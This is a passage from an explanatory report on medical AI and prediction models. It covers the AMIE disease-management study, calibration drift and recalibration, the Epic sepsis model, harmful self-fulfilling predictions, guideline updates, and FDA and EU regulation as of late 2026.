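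These methods reduce errors from small samples but do not remove confounding. A treatment can still look effective in thousands of records because doctors chose it for healthier patients.

### AMIE over three visits

A language model can also revise a plan by following published guidelines instead of learning from the outcomes in hospital records. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AMIE, a research system from Google. One part of AMIE talks to the patient by text and maintains a patient summary, a differential diagnosis and a treatment plan from one visit to the next. Another part searches 627 guideline documents, reads about six of them in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one.

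The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in Canada and India on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors played the patients and did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. At the second and third visits, they brought new symptoms, test results or responses to treatment. The doctors could search the same guidelines as AMIE. Specialists then judged the plans without knowing who had written them.

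| Share of plans that met the standard, AMIE against doctors | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments specific enough | 94% v. 67% | 90% v. 70% | 91% v. 70% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89% v. 75% | 91% v. 76% | 93% v. 81% |
| Tests specific enough | 91% v. 91% | 99% v. 84% | 100% v. 88% |

AMIE's overall plan was appropriate more often than the doctors' at the first visit (88% against 74%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant at later visits. AMIE also recommended appropriate treatments more often at the second visit (85% against 71%). The doctors were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the follow-up visits, but this could be due to chance. The specialists and actors also rated skills such as monitoring the patient and adjusting the plan. Typically, about half of these comparisons were ties, AMIE was rated higher in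 42%, and the doctors were rated higher in 8%.

The results show that AMIE could take in new information and still produce plans at least as good as the doctors'. They are weaker evidence about whether it revises a plan correctly when its own treatment fails, because the scripts specified how the patient responded to treatment before anyone had chosen one. A poor plan at the first visit therefore had little chance to make the patient worse at the second. The study also did not test whether AMIE would do better without its earlier diagnosis, although Zeng and Zhang found that small models became less accurate when they saw their own previous estimates.

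Some features of the test favoured AMIE. The researchers wrote the cases to match British guidelines, which doctors in Canada and India do not normally use, and many of the standards rewarded following those guidelines or giving precise instructions. Precise doses are useful only if they are correct, and on a separate set of 600 questions about drugs, AMIE answered 58% of the harder ones correctly with reference material, compared with 48% for doctors. But the visits were only a day or two apart, which helped the doctors remember the patient.

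*How AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health conditions* (Schaekermann, 2026) reports that *Nature* published the research in June 2026 and that Google has started a nationwide study of AI in real virtual consultations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE has also talked to real patients before urgent primary care appointments, and that the human supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. In that study, AMIE took histories and suggested diagnoses but did not manage treatment over several visits.

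### The average patient and this one

Even a perfect trial leaves uncertainty about how many patients a treatment helps and how many it harms. The trial measures the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the average outcomes if everyone got the treatment and if nobody did. Suppose a drug lowers deaths from 40 to 35 in every 100 patients. It may have saved five people and killed nobody, or saved 15 and killed ten others. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because each patient either got the drug or didn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

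Researchers can estimate a treatment's effect more narrowly, in patients who share characteristics such as age or disease severity. Weisenthal gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. A guideline may recommend them to everyone whose risk of heart disease is above 10%, but if they work less well at some ages, that cut-off will be wrong for patients of those ages. An estimate for a group of similar patients is still an average, and two patients in the group may respond differently. The "personalised" treatment effects that software offers are normally averages of this kind.

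For a long-lasting condition, a doctor can sometimes learn more by starting and stopping the treatment several times in the same patient. Wood and colleagues (2020) did this with 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Each received 12 bottles to use one a month in random order: four of statins, four of dummy pills and four empty. On a scale from 0 to 100, symptoms averaged 16.3 in the statin months, 15.4 in the dummy-pill months and 8.0 in the months without tablets. Taking a tablet evidently caused most of the symptoms, whatever was in it. Half of the participants later went back to statins.

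Each participant could compare her months on the drug with her months on placebo, which an ordinary trial doesn't allow. The method works only for a stable illness and a treatment whose effects wear off, so it can't show whether a patient in septic shock would have done better with vasopressin an hour earlier.

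## What should happen when the model or the medical evidence changes?

If patients or medical practice change, a hospital should check whether its model's probabilities still match what happens to patients, and make the smallest correction that removes the error. If the medical evidence changes, the probabilities may still be right while the advice is wrong, so the hospital has to change the treatment threshold or the recommendation. Checking a model gets harder once doctors act on its predictions, because treatment changes the outcomes the hospital would compare them with.

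### Why calibration drifts

Calibration drift is the loss of calibration over time. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* lists several causes, including changes in clinical practice, testing equipment, patients and the spread of disease. New treatments can also make an old model overestimate risk. According to *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a review of models for people with type 2 diabetes, the spread of drugs such as statins and SGLT2 inhibitors can make older models less reliable.

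New recording habits can have the same effect even if the patients don't change. Suppose doctors used to measure lactate only in patients who worried them, so a model learned to treat the test itself as a warning sign. If the hospital starts measuring lactate in everybody on arrival, the model will overestimate everybody's risk.

From 2014 to 2023, *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. All three lost calibration and accuracy. A monitoring program recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The readmission model recovered both calibration and accuracy. The mortality and pneumonia models kept stable calibration but did not regain their accuracy.

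The simplest check is to add up the model's probabilities and compare the total with the number of patients who turn out to have the disease. If the model predicts 20 cases among 100 patients and only ten occur, chance is an unlikely explanation. For a disease with a frequency of 2%, the same comparison requires about 1,000 patients. Some outcomes also take years to appear, so a model that predicts death from prostate cancer within 13 years may be badly out of date before anyone can check its latest predictions.

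### Adjusting, recalibrating or refitting

Suppose the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease falls from 20% to 10%, while the disease's symptoms and test results stay the same. The odds of disease fall from 0.25 to 0.111, so the hospital should divide all the model's odds by 2.25, which changes only the model's intercept.

| Old probability | After adjusting the intercept |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% |
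| 15% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% |

Halving every probability would be wrong because it would give the last patient 40%. At a treatment threshold of 10%, the correction prevents unnecessary treatment of patients whose old probability was between 10% and 20%.

If the probabilities have also become too extreme or too cautious, the hospital has to adjust the slope as well. Neither adjustment is enough when the relationship between one of the model's inputs and the outcome has changed. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of heart disease for 1,000 people with diabetes and 10% for 1,000 people without it. New drugs then lower the true risk in the diabetes group to 10%. Adjusting the intercept to match the new average of 10% changes the predictions to 13.5% for people with diabetes, which is too high, and 6.5% for people without it, which is too low. The developer has to refit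 the model by estimating the weight of each input again from recent patients.

Refitting can correct more errors, but it needs more data because every weight it estimates can pick up chance patterns. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that adjusting the intercept was more reliable than refitting when few recent outcomes were available and the error was similar at all levels of risk. A newer model was not always better. They recommend setting aside recent data for testing and choosing the simplest update that corrects the drift. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* similarly advises hospitals to set limits in advance and, when a model crosses one, to adjust the intercept and slope before considering retraining.

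Changes in individual inputs don't always make refitting necessary. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between earlier and later years. But these changes partly cancelled out, so a model tested on the latest patients still ranked them well by risk and had a calibration slope near 1. It only overestimated the risk of death, which an intercept adjustment can correct.

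Moving a model to another hospital raises the same choice. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for a complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels. The complication occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, so the researchers adjusted only the model's intercept. *Learning from drops* adds the option of extending a model with new inputs, such as a blood marker that did not exist when developers built the model.

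### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis from their electronic records, and hundreds of American hospitals have used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the cut-off the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only 12% of the alerts were right, and it missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

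Recalibration could not have fixed this, because the model ranked patients poorly. This may be partly because it relied on doctors' suspicions. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed that they suspected an infection, for example by ordering a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance.

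The pandemic then caused sudden drift. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts because COVID-19 patients were triggering so many. Wong and colleagues studied 24 hospitals and found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the remaining patients were sicker.

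Epic has since overhauled the model. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that a new version used a more standard definition of sepsis and depended less on doctors' antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but local training means one hospital's test no longer shows how well the model works at another. In May 2026, Hekler and Buettner still described the model as "deployed but contested".

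### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

A useful model can look wrong because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose it correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a complication. Their doctors respond by prescribing a drug that halves the risk, so 20 patients have the complication instead of 40. The model then seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two.

If the hospital recalibrates the model on these outcomes, it will give the next 100 such patients a risk of 20%. That is below the treatment threshold of 30%, so their doctors will withhold the drug, and about 40 patients will have the complication rather than 20. To avoid this, developers can have the model estimate the risk *without* the drug. They then need to know who received it and why, which brings back the problem of confounding.

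A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. If the model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, they don't get ECMO and more of them die. Their deaths then seem to confirm the prediction. Even if ECMO has since improved enough to save many such patients, the hospital has no new cases to learn this from.

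A prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where the prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. For example, if doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, they can't tell from her death whether she would have survived with treatment.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learn from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. This would help, but doctors may have treated those patients because they seemed stronger than their records suggested. If so, their survival would make treatment look too promising for other patients with poor predictions.

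### How an accurate model can harm patients

Measures of accuracy may not reveal such harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can rank patients at least as well as before while treatment based on it makes some of them worse off.

Their main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it uses a model to select for treatment those most likely to survive six months. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so the model predicts poor survival for patients who have them, and the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

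The table adds invented figures for 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would conclude that it was working better.

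The proof applies under these conditions:

- the model divides patients into two groups by a single feature;
- doctors previously treated everyone or no one, whatever the feature;
- they now treat only the group with the better predicted outcome;
- the mix of patients stays the same;
- treatment never makes the predicted outcome worse in either group.

The AUROC then can't fall. The new policy is harmful if doctors previously treated everyone and the group that loses treatment would have benefited from it. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues also produced harm with a stable or rising AUROC in some cases where treatment helped one group and hurt the other. The proof does not cover models with many inputs, or the more common situation in which doctors already treated only some patients.

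A useful model can also appear to get worse when doctors treat the patients it identifies as high risk. Suppose that without treatment, one group has a 40% risk of a heart attack and another group of the same size has a 10% risk. If doctors use the model to find the first group and halve its risk, the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital might then withdraw the model, even though using it prevents 20 heart attacks in every 100 high-risk patients.

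Calibration is more informative here. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% now do. That gap should prompt someone to ask whether the new policy caused the extra deaths. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 20%, it removes the warning and keeps the harmful policy.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes too far, because treatment can have other effects. If the hospital had instead stopped radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same in this example, and those patients would have avoided the side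 effects.

They argue that the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients treated without it. A before-and-after comparison is easier, but other changes in care can distort it. At a minimum, hospitals should track who gets treatment, how those patients fare and how accurate the model is.

### When the evidence changes

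New research can show that a model's advice is wrong even if its probabilities are still well calibrated. If a trial showed that the net benefit of treating a lung clot was only 4 units instead of 9, the treatment threshold in the earlier example would rise from 10% to 20%. A patient with a correctly estimated probability of 15% should then no longer get the drug, but checking the model's calibration would not reveal this.

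Guideline panels express this kind of epistemic uncertainty with grades. In the widely used GRADE system, they rate the certainty of evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from observational studies usually starts as low. Panels lower the grade if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if some results probably went unpublished. They can raise the grade of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large.

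The panel grades the strength of its recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that many would but a substantial number would not. Neither the strength grade nor the certainty grade is the probability that the treatment will help a particular patient. For example, high-certainty evidence may show that a drug helps one patient in 50. Software that turns a conditional recommendation into "give this drug" hides both the doubt about the evidence and the role of the patient's preferences.

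A guideline committee may meet only every few years, while the evidence can change much faster. Shojania and colleagues (2007) studied 100 systematic reviews, the summaries of research on which guidelines often rely, and found that new evidence had made 23% of them out of date within two years. Developers of living guidelines shorten the delay by continually searching for new studies and revising individual recommendations when the evidence warrants it.

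The World Health Organization has substantially revised its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs as the evidence has changed. In November 2020, it conditionally recommended against remdesivir for patients in hospital. In April 2022, after new trial results, it conditionally recommended the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of hospitalization. That September, it extended the recommendation to patients with severe illness. It also strongly advised against two antibody treatments it had previously recommended, because laboratory tests suggested that they no longer worked against newer variants.

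Software can miss such changes because its rules still contain the old recommendation. A model trained on patient records learns past practice, so OVISS would still recommend vasopressin for most patients with septic shock after a trial found no survival benefit from starting it earlier. A language model may have learned mainly from text written before the change. Giving it guidelines to read, as Google did with AMIE, helps only if somebody removes the outdated ones. A hospital can test for this by keeping a set of cases whose correct treatment has recently changed and running the software on them after every guideline revision.

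### Patients already treated

A doctor who followed the best evidence available did not make a mistake just because the evidence later changed, but she may still have a duty to contact the patient. He needs to know if he is still taking a drug that experts no longer recommend, or if a check-up could prevent delayed harm. If the treatment ended long ago and nothing can now be done, contacting him may only cause worry, though he should still get an honest answer if he asks.

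The case for telling patients is stronger when the software was wrong by the standards of its time. In 2016, Britain's medicines regulator disclosed that SystmOne, record software used in many GP practices, had miscalculated some patients' risk of heart disease. Some people may have taken statins unnecessarily, and others may have gone without statins they needed. The regulator said GPs would contact patients who needed a change in treatment.

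Good records make such a review much smaller. Suppose a hospital has given a drug to 10,000 people and the treatment threshold then rises from 10% to 20%. If the software stored each probability, the hospital can look first at the patients between those figures, who might number 1,500. If it stored only "treat", someone has to reassess all 10,000. The record should include:

- the version of the model and of any guideline it used;
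- the inputs as they stood at the time, including missing ones;
- the stated probability and the treatment threshold;
- what the clinician saw, and what she decided.

For a language model, the hospital should also keep the full instructions, any documents the model retrieved, and its answer. The hospital can't rely on running the case again, because the answer may differ and the company may have retired that version of the model.

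### The rules in late 2026

American rules depend on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains which software falls outside the device rules in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Such software must work from ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's judgment without replacing it, and let her review the basis for its advice. The 2022 version of the guidance was criticised for adding conditions that the law did not contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the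 software meets the other criteria.

Urgency also affects whether software is regulated as a device, because a doctor in a hurry can't check its reasoning. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt from the device rules, but not if it estimates the risk for the next 24 hours. Under the guidance, software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device, which is hard to reconcile with Hekler and Buettner's description of the Epic model as exempt.

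For AI that does count as a device, a company would normally need new authorisation for each significant change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the company submits a plan that lists future changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without seeking authorisation again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says a plan can cover, for example, retraining a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. Adding a new kind of prediction would need a new submission.

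The FDA's December 2024 text of this guidance says a plan should identify what triggers retraining, such as observed drift. The company should test the changed model on separate data and compare it with both the original and the latest version. If the changed model fails the preset criteria and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and leave the change out.

In the European Union, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, and an independent body must assess it. The maker must monitor the software after sale and submit substantial changes for assessment. The AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, but a regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new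 dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission can also limit the Act's requirements where medical device laws already contain similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

| | Uncertainty | Monitoring | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance for software outside the device rules | Show missing or unexpected data, test results and groups with untested performance | Nothing specific | Keep sources current and show a guideline's date or version |
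| FDA change control plans | Set performance measures and pass marks for each change | Watch for drift, harm and worse results in subgroups, and plan when to restore the old version | Make only the listed changes and tell users about them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | State accuracy, known limits and performance in particular groups | Keep automatic logs, monitor after sale and report serious incidents | Reassess substantial changes unless the first assessment covered them |

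The FDA documents are recommendations, although a company that departs from an authorised plan can break the law. None of the three sets of rules requires a calibrated probability for each patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also object that the FDA's earlier principles for monitoring focus on predictive performance, which can stay high while patients come to harm. The AI Act addresses feedback loops only in systems that keep learning after sale, but the radiotherapy model could cause harm without any further learning.

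The minimum periods for keeping records are also short if a hospital needs to review past treatment. The AI Act requires hospitals and other users to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, but the World Health Organization took 17 months to change its first advice on remdesivir. American device makers had to keep their quality records for the expected life of the device and at least two years, but those records need not include each patient's prediction. A hospital that wants to find the patients affected by a later change should therefore save each prediction in the patient's medical record.
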